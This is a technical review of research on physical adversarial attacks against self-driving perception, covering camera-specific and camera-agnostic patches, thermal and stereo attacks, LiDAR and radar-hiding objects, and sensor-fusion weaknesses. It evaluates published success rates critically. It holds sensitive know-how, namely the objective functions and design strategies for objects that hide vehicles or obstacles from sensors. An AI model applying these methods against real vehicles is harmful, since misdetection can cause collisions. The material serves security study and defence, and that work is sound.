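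The ISP then fills in the two colours missing at each pixel, reduces noise, corrects the colour balance and adjusts the brightness range. Noise reduction can erase part of a pattern, and sharpening can exaggerate its edges. *All You Need is RAW* (2021) points out that designers can't easily simulate a particular ISP, because the hardware is proprietary and users don't know how it behaves. Video compression may follow. It usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness, so a pattern that relies on fine colour contrasts loses more detail than one that relies on brightness.

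Noise differs between cameras too. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) photographed unchanged scenes at 30-second intervals under controlled conditions. Between photographs, about 90% of pixels changed on a stereo camera, 74% on a phone and 72% on a dashboard camera. They tested their attacks only with the stereo camera, where patches pasted into the images lowered two detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but printed versions lowered it only to 0.90. Knowing which camera will be used isn't enough if the design process doesn't account for how that camera affects the image.

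### Attacks tied to one camera

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) showed that an attack can depend on the camera even when the classifier stays the same. The researchers photographed images on a monitor, slightly altered the raw sensor readings and passed them through four image signal processors (ISPs). Two were commercial chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali-C71. The other two were simple programs, one that only filled in missing colours and one that also smoothed the image.

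The chips don't provide gradients, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each one. Even when an imitation's output looked right, its gradients were often too inaccurate for the attack. The researchers got much better results after retraining the imitations on altered images like those the attack would produce.

| ISP used in the design | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Smoothing program | Basic program |
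| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Smoothing program | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
| Basic program | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

Each trial is one image. When the ISP matched the design, an attack succeeded only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label. With any other ISP, any wrong label counted, so the drop would have been larger if both cases had used the same standard. Attacks designed for the smoothing program nearly always worked on the basic one, but attacks designed for the basic program worked on the smoothing one for only 40.4% of images. This is probably because changes that survive smoothing also work without it, whereas smoothing may remove changes that weren't designed for it.

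Phan and colleagues then tried to make the attack work on one camera only, by minimising:

$L(f(x+\delta), t) + \sum_i L(f_i(x+\delta), f_i(x))$

Here $f$ is the targeted camera's ISP followed by the classifier, and $t$ is the chosen wrong label. Each $f_i$ is another ISP followed by the same classifier, and the term for $f_i$ penalises any change from its original prediction. The attack's success rate stayed above 92% on the targeted ISP, while transfer fell below 5% on the other commercial chips and to zero on the simple programs.

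A similar attack targeted one of two lenses, with the ISP held constant. It succeeded about 90% of the time on the targeted lens and less than 10% on the other. The patterns for the two lenses had detail at different scales, and Phan and colleagues think each used the scales that its lens transmitted best.

These experiments showed that a camera-specific attack is possible, but they are weak evidence of how camera-specific an ordinary patch is. The ISP attack edited sensor data directly, and the lens attack used a monitor squarely facing the camera. Both also used faint changes, which are more fragile than a bold print.

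### The same prints on six devices

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, tested printed patches by photographing people with two standalone cameras and four phones, then running the photographs through the detector YOLOv5. Their own method, the Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP), uses a neural network to simulate a camera's image signal processor (ISP) with adjustable colour, tone and noise-reduction settings.

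EOT would average the patch's effect over random settings. CAP instead looks for a patch that works under the least favourable ones:

$\max_P \min_\Theta L(P, \Theta)$

$L$ is the detector's error, $P$ the patch and $\Theta$ the ISP settings. The computer alternately adjusts the patch to increase the error and the settings to reduce it. The table shows the share of photographs in which the detector missed the person.

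| Patch | Sony | Canon | iPhone | Redmi | Huawei | Samsung | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch | 20% | 35% | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 17.5% |
| T-SEA | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| CAP, no simulated ISP | 55% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 85% | 75% | 70.0% |
| CAP, simulated ISP but no opposing adjustment | 75% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 80% | 50% | 68.3% |
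| CAP, complete | 95% | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 95% | 95.8% |

AdvPatch's success rate ranged from zero to 35% depending on the device, but each figure comes from only 20 photographs, so chance could account for much of that spread. The detector's confidence is better evidence for a camera effect. In the same scenes, it varied considerably between devices for people with patches and stayed fairly stable for people without them.

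T-SEA transferred well between detectors in its designers' digital tests, but it hid the person in only one of 120 photographs. Evidently, a patch that transfers between models can still fail when it is printed and photographed.

Simulating the camera explains only part of CAP's lead. Without a simulated ISP, the patch averaged 70%, far above AdvPatch, so other design choices account for most of the difference. Adding the ISP without the opposing adjustment didn't help. Adding both raised the average by 26 points and shrank the gap between the best and worst devices from 30 points to 10, though some narrowing is inevitable as rates approach 100%.

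The digital results from Wei, Wang and colleagues don't fit well with their claim that ISPs inherently weaken attacks. AdvPatch succeeded on 19.7% of people in the original images and on 22.9% to 38.3% under four simulated ISP settings. The success rate of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%, but AdvPatch's lead over noise grew under all four settings, so an ISP can evidently strengthen a patch as well as weaken it.

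An attacker can also design the pattern using a real camera. Biton and colleagues project a pattern onto the object, photograph it, adjust the pattern and repeat. This accounts for the camera's processing without simulating it, but the pattern may suit the attacker's camera better than the target's. CAP's results are more encouraging for an attacker who doesn't know the target camera, although its six devices were all consumer products, not car cameras.

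### Thermal cameras need a different signal

A thermal camera records infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. The total power a surface emits per unit area is

$M = \epsilon\sigma T^4$

where $T$ is its absolute temperature, $\sigma$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is its *emissivity*, a measure from 0 to 1 of how readily it radiates. A jacket at 30°C emits about 14% more than a wall at 20°C with the same emissivity. Coloured inks on the same sheet usually have nearly the same temperature and emissivity, so a pattern that is vivid to an ordinary camera looks almost uniform to a thermal one. Strong sun may warm the dark areas more and leave a faint trace.

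*Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) optimises the patch's outline instead of its colours. The patches look plain white to an ordinary camera and block body heat, so the outline also shows up in the thermal image. An evolutionary search starts with circles, changes their outlines and keeps the shapes that most reduce the detectors' scores. The search needs only those scores, not the models' gradients.

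The search has to fool two detectors, one for each camera. For each, it measures progress as

$D = \dfrac{s_{clean} - s_{patch}}{s_{clean} - \text{threshold}}$

where $s$ is the person's detection score. The detector misses the person once $D$ exceeds 1. The search ranks each shape by the lower of its two values. Suppose one shape scores 1.2 on the visible detector and 0.3 on the infrared one, while another scores 0.7 on both. The first has the higher total, but the search prefers the second because its weaker result is better. In digital tests, this rule fooled both detectors on 73.3% of images, compared with 50.8% when the search used the total. Ordinary shapes such as circles and squares, with the same size and position, managed only 5.2%, so the effect depends heavily on the outline.

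The physical tests used a standing person indoors, 4 m from the cameras and facing them, and then changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Successful frames |
| --- | --- |
| Standard | 73.5% |
| 15 degrees to either side | 67.0% |
| 30 degrees to either side | 46.5% |
| 6 m away | 71.0% |
| Sitting | 61.5% |
| Outdoors | 57.0% |

A flat shape looks only 13% narrower at 30 degrees, yet the success rate fell by more than a third. The small loss at 6 m is weak evidence of how the attack would perform at driving distances. Each scenario consisted of about 200 frames from a 20-second video of someone who hardly moved, so the frames are far from independent. A later version, *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023), simulates the distortion from oblique views during the search and extends the method to vehicles.

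Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, argue that plain white is too weak against visible-light detectors. They first optimise a polygon to fool the infrared detector, then fill it with coloured squares optimised to fool the visible-light detector. In physical tests on vehicles, the patch fooled the infrared detector in every trial at all five angles, from 30 degrees on one side to 30 degrees on the other. It fooled the visible-light detector in 87.5% of trials overall. That rate was 100% at angles up to 15 degrees, but 50% and 81.8% at the two 30-degree positions.

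The coloured squares may matter less than the two-stage design suggests. In digital tests, the full patch fooled both detectors in 98.2% of cases and a single-colour version in 90.0%. The physical tests didn't include a single-colour patch. Hu and Shi describe physical tests with only one phone and one low-resolution thermal camera, although they say the patch works regardless of camera model.

University of Florida researchers found that heat sources could make the thermal cameras in vehicles and drones detect obstacles that aren't there, according to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the camera.

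### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A *stereo camera* views a scene through two lenses side by side and infers distance from how far each object shifts between the two images. For lenses a distance $B$ apart, with a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object at distance $Z$ shifts by

$d = fB/Z$

pixels. If $f$ is 1,200 and the lenses are 0.2 m apart, an object 10 m away shifts by 24 pixels. Software finds the shift by comparing each small area in one image with areas along the same row of the other and choosing the best match.

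Repeating patterns create false matches. If stripes repeat every 6 pixels, shifts of 18, 24 and 30 pixels all line up equally well. The software may therefore place the object at 13.3 m or 8 m instead of 10 m. Xing and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, express this as

$C(x, d) \approx C(x, d + ns)$

where $C$ is the mismatch at pixel $x$ for a shift of $d$, $s$ is the spacing of the repeats in pixels, and $n$ is any whole number.

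The size of the error depends on the camera. If the real spacing between repeats is $P$, a match that is off by $n$ repeats gives a false distance of

$Z' = Z \cdot \dfrac{B}{B + nP}$

With the lenses 0.2 m apart, the example's false matches give 80% or 133% of the true distance. If the lenses were 0.4 m apart, the nearest false matches would give 89% or 114%. The same stripes can therefore mislead both cameras, but a single mismatched repeat would cause a smaller error in the camera with the wider lens spacing.

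Repetition alone doesn't always cause a depth error. When Xing and colleagues put a simple repeating pattern on a small patch 7 m away, the software estimated its distance as 7.1 m, probably because the patch's edges and surroundings helped it find the right match. Their more structured design fooled two stereo-matching networks and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* announced further work on this weakness, due to appear at a computer security conference in November. Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities tested several sensors, conventional matching algorithms and AI models, and found the same vulnerability in all of them. In one test, a checkerboard-like pattern projected onto the back of a vehicle made the perception system place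 part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers tested in simulation and with a real vehicle at a controlled site.

The announcement doesn't name the systems or give the size of the depth errors, so it's hard to judge how serious they were. But the effect plausibly carries over widely, because conventional algorithms and AI models both have to match the same two images. Rampazzi points out that the problem can also arise naturally, without an attacker, and striped fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause it.

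### Why single-camera depth patches may fail on stereo

A network that estimates depth from one image can't measure how objects shift between views, so it has to rely on learned cues, such as the apparent size of a familiar object. An adversarial pattern can disrupt those cues. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, Zheng (2024) covers a whole vehicle with such a pattern because flat patches work from only a limited range of viewpoints.

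The same pattern could leave a stereo camera's distance estimate unchanged. The pattern is on the vehicle's surface, so it shifts between the two views by the amount that matches the vehicle's true distance. Its bold details may even make it easier to match points correctly between the views.

Someone editing image files can change a stereo camera's left and right images separately, but a printed object appears in both, shifted from one to the other. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, describe earlier pixel-optimised stereo attacks as limited to digital images and fixed views. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) accounts for the shift by rendering a textured 3D object into both views at the correct positions. It then optimises the texture so that the object's estimated depth blends into the background, and it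 reports success in real stereo captures as well as in simulation.

### One property or two

Ordinary colour cameras all record reflected visible light, so a print designed for one can work on another even if the designer didn't plan for it. Differences in image processing may weaken the pattern, but designers can simulate that processing. Stereo cameras usually record visible light too, but they estimate distance from how far an object shifts between two images, so a pattern can appear perfectly in both without changing the estimate.

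Simulating colour processing can't make a print show up in a thermal image. The visible-infrared patches work because they are designed from the start to change both the object's colour and the heat it gives off, with the same outline for both changes. That is a harder design problem than ordinary transfer, and success on each camera separately doesn't establish success on both at once. If a patch fools the visible detector in 80% of frames and the infrared detector in 70%, it could fool both in anywhere from 50% to 70% of frames. Multiplying the two rates gives 56%, but that assumes the patch fails independently on each camera, and an awkward viewing angle can spoil the outline for both.

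## Can one object fool cameras, LiDAR and radar?

Many self-driving cars carry LiDAR and radar as well as cameras. LiDAR and radar each send out a signal and measure its echo, which printed colours change very little. To hide something from all three sensors, an object has to use its shape, material or position as well as its colours.

### How LiDAR builds a point cloud

A LiDAR fires short infrared laser pulses in known directions and times their echoes. If an echo returns after a time $\Delta t$, the surface that reflected it is at a distance of

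$d = c\,\Delta t/2$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A delay of 200 nanoseconds means 30 m. Each distance, together with the direction of its pulse, gives one point in space, and a full sweep gives a *point cloud*. The sensor also records the strength of each echo, which depends partly on how well the surface reflects infrared light.

Point clouds are much coarser than images. The LiDAR used for KITTI, a standard set of driving recordings, has 64 beams spaced about 0.4 degrees apart (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*). At 10 m the beams land 7 cm apart, so about 14 of them hit an upright object 1 m tall. At 30 m only about 5 do. Many detectors then divide the space around the car into small cells, summarize each cell with simple figures such as its number of points and their average height, and pass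 these to a neural network that outputs 3D boxes.

A flat print doesn't change the distance each LiDAR pulse travels. Stickers therefore barely affect the point cloud, as Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Ink can change the strength of the echo, but inks that look very different in a camera image may reflect infrared about equally well. Some detectors ignore echo strength. Echo strength also varies considerably between LiDAR models, according to Cheng and colleagues, so a pattern that relied on it would probably transfer poorly.

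### How radar finds a peak

Automotive radar usually transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily. While the echo is on its way, the transmitter moves on to a higher frequency, and the gap between the two frequencies gives the distance:

$\Delta f = 2Sd/c$

where $S$ is the rate at which the frequency rises. If $S$ is 30 MHz per microsecond, a car 30 m away produces a gap of 6 MHz. The radar mixes the outgoing and returning waves and uses a Fourier transform to separate the different gaps, so each reflecting object appears as a peak at its distance. Radar copes well with rain and fog but captures much less detail than a camera or LiDAR, as Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) note in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception.

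A stronger echo produces a higher peak. Noise and stray reflections produce peaks too, so the radar keeps only peaks above a threshold. It recalculates this threshold from the background noise to keep the rate of false alarms steady. Suppose the threshold is five times the average noise and a car's peak is 40. If the average noise is 2, the threshold is 10, and the peak has to fall by more than three-quarters for the radar to miss the car. If the average noise is 4, the threshold is 20, and a fall of just over half is enough.

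Automotive radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm. A layer of ink is far thinner, so ordinary printing has little effect on the radar echo. The object's shape and material matter much more. Metal reflects nearly all of the wave, and smooth metal reflects it like a mirror, so a flat metal sheet returns a strong echo when it faces the radar but sends most of the energy elsewhere when tilted.

### Hiding a car from LiDAR with a shape on its roof

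Since LiDAR responds to shape, an attacker can optimise a shape in much the same way as a printed pattern. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, designed an object that sits on a car's roof and hides the whole car. They started with a sphere made of small triangles and moved the corners of the triangles to minimise

$\sum_i -o_i \log(1-s_i) + \lambda L_{smooth}$

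where $s_i$ is the confidence of each box the detector proposes near the car and $o_i$ is that box's overlap with the car's true position. A box with an overlap of 0.8 adds 1.84 to the sum when its confidence is 0.9, but only 0.18 when its confidence is 0.2. $L_{smooth}$ keeps the surface smooth, like the total-variation penalty for prints.

Software calculated where the laser pulses would hit the object and added those points to recorded KITTI scans. Some detectors contain steps that block gradients, so for the comparison below, Tu and colleagues used an evolutionary search that needed only the detectors' scores. Each trial is one car in one scan, and the attack succeeds if the detector found the car before the object was added but not afterwards.

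| Designed on | Tested on PIXOR | Tested on PointRCNN | Tested on PointPillar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIXOR | 77.3% | 20.1% | 8.2% |
| PointRCNN | 33.3% | 32.3% | 20.5% |
| PointPillar | 54.9% | 28.4% | 57.5% |

As with printed patches, transfer was much stronger in some directions than others. Objects designed on PointPillar often fooled PIXOR, but hardly any designed on PIXOR fooled PointPillar. PointRCNN was the hardest to fool because it proposes a box from every point. A nearby car returns a great many points, so the attack almost never worked on PointRCNN at close range.

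The success rates need careful interpretation because a detection counted only if its box, seen from above, overlapped the true one by more than 0.7 (intersection over union). A box of the right size shifted lengthwise by a fifth of the car's length overlaps by 0.67. The car would count as hidden even though the detector reported it about a metre from its true position, which would probably still make a following vehicle brake.

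Ordinary cargo also hid some cars. An unaltered couch on the roof made PIXOR miss 23.3% of cars, and a subtly reshaped couch raised that to 68.6%. For a chair, the rates were 14.1% and 23.3%. PIXOR seems to be vulnerable partly because cars with furniture on the roof are rare in the training data. When Tu and colleagues retrained PIXOR with random objects on car roofs and then redesigned the attack against the new version, the success rate for free-form shapes fell from 77.3% to 14.4%.

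*A Survey of Robustness and Safety of 2D and 3D Deep Learning* (2023) notes that the rooftop attack still existed only in simulation. Cheng and colleagues later repeated the method on five detectors and found much smaller effects. On PointPillars (which Tu and colleagues call PointPillar), the designed object reduced average precision by 12.2%, and a plain sphere reduced it by 7.1%. On another detector, PV-RCNN, the designed object reduced it less than the sphere did, by 2.3% compared with 6.5%. These figures don't directly contradict the earlier ones, because a relative loss of average precision isn't the same measure as the share of cars missed. But they do show how much of the effect can come from having any object on the roof.

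Cheng and colleagues' improved designs lowered the five detectors' performance by about 8% to 27% on KITTI. On scans from the CARLA simulator, however, a plain sphere lowered one detector's performance by 43.9%, slightly more than the 43.0% from their best design. They also 3D-printed an object and put it on a small model car in front of a real LiDAR. The attack worked, but they present it as a demonstration and give no success rate.

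### One shape for a camera and a LiDAR

Shape also changes what a camera records, because it alters an object's outline and shading. Cao and colleagues used this to attack both sensors with a single object. Their method, MSF-ADV, starts from an ordinary object $S$, such as a traffic cone, and looks for an altered shape $S'$ that the vehicle fails to detect:

minimise $\mathbb{E}_t\,[\,C_{cam}(t(S')) + C_{lidar}(t(S')) + \lambda R(S')\,]$ subject to $\|S' - S\| \le \epsilon$

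$C_{cam}$ and $C_{lidar}$ are the confidence scores that the camera and LiDAR networks give the object after software renders it into a photograph and a point cloud of the same scene. The same random rotations and shifts $t$ apply to both, as they would for a real object. $R$ favours smooth, printable surfaces. $\epsilon$ limits how much the shape can change, while the colours stay fixed.

The target systems came from Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving platforms. Both run a separate network for each sensor and combine the results by fixed rules. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when neither network detected the object, because the rules cannot recover an object that both networks missed.

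The LiDAR half of the problem has an awkward step. A point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement usually changes nothing, and the search has no gradient to follow. Cao and colleagues replaced this yes-or-no value with a smooth one. In one dimension, for a cell of width $L$ and a point at distance $u$ from its centre, it is

$\frac{1}{2}\left[1 - \tanh\left(\mu\left(u - \tfrac{L}{2}\right)\right)\right]$

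where $\mu$ sets how sharply the value drops at the edge. With $L = 1$ and $\mu = 10$, a point 0.3 from the centre counts as 98% inside, one at 0.45 as 73% and one at 0.55 as 27%. The computer can now tell which way to move a point near the edge.

Cao and colleagues tested four pairings of a camera network and a LiDAR network on 100 recorded scenes, rendering the object into one frame of each. The networks detected every unaltered object, but both missed the altered traffic cones and benches in every scene and the altered toy cars in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random dents of similar size in the cone succeeded in only 8% of scenes, and an evolutionary search without gradients succeeded in 9%, so the attack depended on gradients. Halving the permitted change in shape lowered the cone's success rate from 100% to 93%, and halving it again lowered the rate to 76%.

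The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew both networks in full and could record the chosen road in advance. The researchers also appear to have designed a separate object for each scene.

The physical tests were smaller. Early in the project, Cao and colleagues tested a full-size 3D-printed cube using a vehicle with a roof-mounted LiDAR. They then lost access to the vehicle, so they tested the camera and LiDAR together only in miniature, with a printed cone on a paper road.

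| Test | Sensors | Ordinary object detected | Altered object missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-size cube | LiDAR | 84 of 99 frames | 107 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, networks used in the design | Camera and LiDAR | 19 of 20 positions | 18 of 20 positions |
| Miniature cone, another LiDAR network | Camera and LiDAR | 16 of 20 positions | 17 of 20 positions |

The cube result is strong for LiDAR, but all the frames came from one object on one road. In the miniature test, the 20 positions were close together and represented a cone only 3 to 3.5 m from the car. The researchers also enlarged the miniature point clouds nearly sevenfold before running the detector, which magnified any LiDAR errors, so a 2 cm error in distance would become 13 cm.

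Cao and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in a simulator, where a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for an ordinary cone every time. By late April 2021, they had informed 31 companies of the weakness, and 17 had replied.

### Adding radar

MSF-ADV left out radar. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, attacked all three sensors with one type of object, which hides a vehicle behind or beneath it without covering the whole vehicle. The object affects each sensor in a different way:

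- Its printed colours disturb the camera's neural network, like an ordinary adversarial patch.
- Its surface adds laser echoes in some places and blocks them in others, which changes the point cloud that the LiDAR network receives.
- A smooth reflecting surface turns part of the radar wave away, so that the vehicle's echo falls below the threshold.

Zhu and colleagues varied the object's properties one at a time in simulation and recorded how much each sensor's detection confidence could change. Position had a large effect on all three sensors. Orientation changed the radar's confidence by 0.65 on average, but the LiDAR's by only 0.15 and the camera's by 0.12. The researchers assumed that colour has no effect on LiDAR or radar.

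The design method relies on this separation. It first searches for positions that mislead the LiDAR network and also give the object a good chance against the camera and radar, and then adjusts the colours for the camera and the orientation for the radar. For radar, the score to be lowered is

$\dfrac{1}{1 + \exp(f_t - f(d^*))}$

where $f(d^*)$ is the height of the peak at the vehicle's true distance and $f_t$ is the threshold. The score is 0.5 when the two are equal and falls towards zero as the peak sinks into the noise.

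Zhu and colleagues tested the objects using a real car fitted with a LiDAR, a camera and a 77 GHz radar. In two scenes, they drove it towards another car, from 30 m away to 5 m.

| Frames in which the sensor detected the car ahead | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the objects (343 frames) | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| With the objects (351 frames) | 4% | 7% | 0% |

All three sensors missed the car in 90% of frames. None detected it from beyond 15 m, but at least one detected it in 24% of frames between 10 m and 5 m. Judging by the camera figures, more than 40% of all frames came from this closest range, so the overall rate understates how well the attack worked farther away. In another test, with the objects attached to the target car, detection rates fell to 6% for LiDAR, 1% for the camera and zero for radar.

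This is stronger physical evidence than the miniature cone, because all three sensors were on a full-size moving vehicle. But the assumptions favored the attacker, who knew the whole perception system, had recordings or simulations of the same sensors, and chose the road, background, weather and target vehicle in advance. The researchers designed the objects for those scenes.

The road tests also lacked a plain object for comparison. In simulation, objects at random positions hid the car from all three sensors in 1% of scenes, compared with 94% for the full method, so careful positioning matters. But those tests can't separate the effect of the printed colours from that of covering part of the car. The reflecting surface works on radar by reducing the signal, which isn't strictly an adversarial example because this kind of radar processing applies a threshold and contains no trained model.

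### Joint design is different from transfer

Each of these objects contains a feature designed for each sensor it fools, much as the visible-infrared patches combined a change of colour with a change of heat. The results therefore don't show that adversarial patterns carry over from cameras to LiDAR or radar.

Transfer between models depends on how well their gradients align. If a LiDAR detector uses only the positions of points, changing the colours printed on an object doesn't affect the detector's loss. Its gradient with respect to those colours is zero, so neither a bolder pattern nor a better surrogate camera model would help the attack transfer.

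In simulations, Zhu and colleagues tested an earlier type of rooftop object, designed to hide a car from cameras and LiDAR, on a system that also had radar. The camera detected the car in 1% of scenes and the LiDAR in 51%, but the radar detected it in all of them.

Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, separated the effects of attacking each sensor more cleanly. They altered the colours and shape of a traffic cone and inserted it digitally into recorded driving scenes. They then tested two fusion detectors, which combine camera and LiDAR data inside a neural network. Each detector received the altered cone in one sensor's data and the ordinary cone in the other's. The figures are average confidence scores for the cone, so lower ones mean a stronger attack.

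| Data showing the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.443 | 0.543 |
| Camera only | 0.372 | 0.049 |
| LiDAR only | 0.241 | 0.366 |
| Both | 0.180 | 0.017 |

The pattern nearly hid the cone from DeepInteraction through the camera data alone, even though the LiDAR data still showed an ordinary cone. This detector evidently relies heavily on its camera. A pattern can therefore defeat a system with several sensors while affecting only one of them.

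Shape, by contrast, affects the data from both sensors, so a shape designed only to fool a camera could in principle mislead a LiDAR too. A fair test would be to optimise the shape for one sensor and measure its effect on the other, but none of the results above come from such a test.

There is also little evidence on whether these objects can fool fusion systems that their designers have never seen. Zhu and colleagues reduced detection from 100% to 10% or less on six other fusion systems, but they redesigned the objects for each one. Cui and colleagues also designed a separate cone for each detector. Cao and colleagues tested their toy cars on pairings of networks other than the ones used in the design, and about 75% of attacks succeeded on average. But they used two camera networks and two LiDAR networks, so 8 of the 12 possible transfers between pairings keep one of the two networks the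 same.

Even redesigning an object for a new system doesn't guarantee success. When Cui and colleagues adapted MSF-ADV to their detectors, it hid the cone in 72.5% of placements on DeepInteraction but only 3.0% on BEVFusion. The adapted attack had to find one shape for all scenes, which is harder than designing one for each. Their own method, which changes colours as well as shape, reached 100% on DeepInteraction and 80.7% on BEVFusion.

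Those rates also depend on how the simulation handles earlier LiDAR sweeps. BEVFusion combines the latest sweep with nine earlier ones, recorded as the car moved. In a separate comparison, the attack succeeded in 82.3% of placements when the software recalculated the cone's points for each earlier position of the car, but in 58.6% when it copied the latest points into the earlier sweeps. Cui and colleagues haven't yet built the cone or tested it with real sensors. Khan and colleagues also found few studies of sensor fusion and limited real-world testing across the wider field.

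## Does combining sensors protect a vehicle?

Some objects can fool cameras, LiDAR and radar together, but most physical attacks are simpler and affect only one sensor. Many researchers therefore treat *sensor fusion*, which combines data or detections from several sensors, as a defence in itself. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, 16 proposed a defence based on several sensors, often with no evidence that it would stop the attack in question. Only seven studies attacked a fusion system.

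### The argument from redundancy

The argument that fusion protects a vehicle has three premises:

- An attacker can't corrupt every sensor at once.
- One uncorrupted sensor is enough to perceive the scene.
- The system knows which sensor to trust.

Redundancy works well against ordinary faults because they are largely independent. Suppose a camera misses 1% of objects and a LiDAR misses 2%. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same object only 0.02% of the time. But an attacker can cause both misses on purpose, in which case multiplying the two rates no longer gives the chance that both sensors fail. The multi-sensor objects show that a well-prepared attacker can do this, although it takes far more work than printing a patch. The other two premises matter more, because an attacker who can defeat the system through one sensor doesn't need to fool the rest.

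Whether one uncorrupted sensor is enough depends partly on the task. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* points out that only the camera can read traffic signs, lane markings and the colour of traffic lights. A LiDAR can detect a flat plate beside the road but can't read the word on it, so adding one does little against an adversarial stop sign. But a camera and a LiDAR can each detect cars and pedestrians, so for these objects the protection depends on how the system combines the two.

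### Three ways to combine sensors

Apollo and Autoware use the simplest method, which merges finished detections from separate networks by a fixed rule. An error in the camera network stays in the camera's list of objects until the merge, when the rule determines whether it affects the combined result.

| Rule for reporting an object | Sensors a hiding attack must fool | Sensors an appearing attack must fool |
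| --- | --- | --- |
| Either of two sensors detects it | Both | Either one |
| Both sensors detect it | Either one | Both |
| At least two of three sensors detect it | Two | Two |

When a car combines two sensors, a rule that makes real objects harder to hide also makes fake ones easier to create. For example, a car that accepts a detection from either sensor misses an object only if both sensors miss it, but it brakes for every false alarm from either one. Real systems often give one sensor more weight, which makes that sensor a better target. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) suggest that earlier attacks through LiDAR alone succeeded against Apollo because it gave LiDAR results more weight.

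Most recent detectors instead combine *learned features*, the numbers that each sensor's network computes before it identifies any object. Let $a_j$ be the camera features and $b_k$ the LiDAR features. The next layer computes fused features such as

$c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}a_j + \sum_k v_{ik}b_k$

where $w$ and $v$ are weights learned in training. If a patch changes one camera feature, $a_1$, by $\Delta$, each fused feature becomes $c_i + w_{i1}\Delta$. The error spreads to every fused feature whose weight for $a_1$ isn't zero, and later layers can't separate it from the LiDAR's contribution.

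Giving a sensor a low weight offers only limited protection. Suppose a fused feature is 0.2 times a camera feature plus 0.8 times a LiDAR feature. If both inputs are 1, the fused feature is 1. If a patch pushes the camera feature down to −3, the fused feature falls to 0.2, even though the LiDAR has four times the weight. If the sensors voted instead, a fooled camera would have only one vote, however wrong it was. Real networks usually rescale their features, which limits such extremes.

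Fusion can also happen at the level of the *data*, where information from one sensor supplements the other's input. Some systems turn image pixels into extra 3D points and add them to the point cloud, so an error in the image creates false points. Others attach image features to each LiDAR point. In a third design, a camera network first finds objects in the image, and the system then examines only the LiDAR points in those directions. If the camera network misses a pedestrian, the system never examines the LiDAR points that show the pedestrian. (Researchers often call data fusion "early" and detection fusion "late", but some count feature fusion as early too.)

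Combining data or features also requires precise timing. *DejaVu*, a study cited in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), delayed LiDAR data by one frame, and a detector's mAP fell by 88.5% even though neither sensor had recorded anything false.

### Attacking the camera alone

Cheng and colleagues tested whether a patch that affects only the camera can defeat a system that also has LiDAR. The camera seems a poor target because LiDAR contributes more to 3D detection. For example, the detector DeepInteraction scores 0.699 mAP on a standard driving dataset with both sensors and 0.692 when trained on LiDAR alone.

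The researchers first mapped which parts of the image each detector was sensitive to. They let an optimization program alter any pixel but penalized it for each area it altered, so changes remained only where they did the most damage. For four of the six fusion detectors, the sensitive areas were mainly the objects themselves. For the other two, both called BEVFusion but built by different groups, they covered the whole scene, including the road.

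The researchers then designed two kinds of patch, one placed on the road to hide everything nearby and one placed on a vehicle to hide that vehicle. For the road patch, they used a recording of a car waiting at a traffic light, designing the patch on the first half of the frames and testing it on the second half. They split another recording the same way for the vehicle patch. They inserted both kinds of patch digitally into the images and left the LiDAR data unchanged.

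| Detector | mAP, no patch | mAP, road patch | Target vehicle's score, no patch | Target vehicle's score, patch on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
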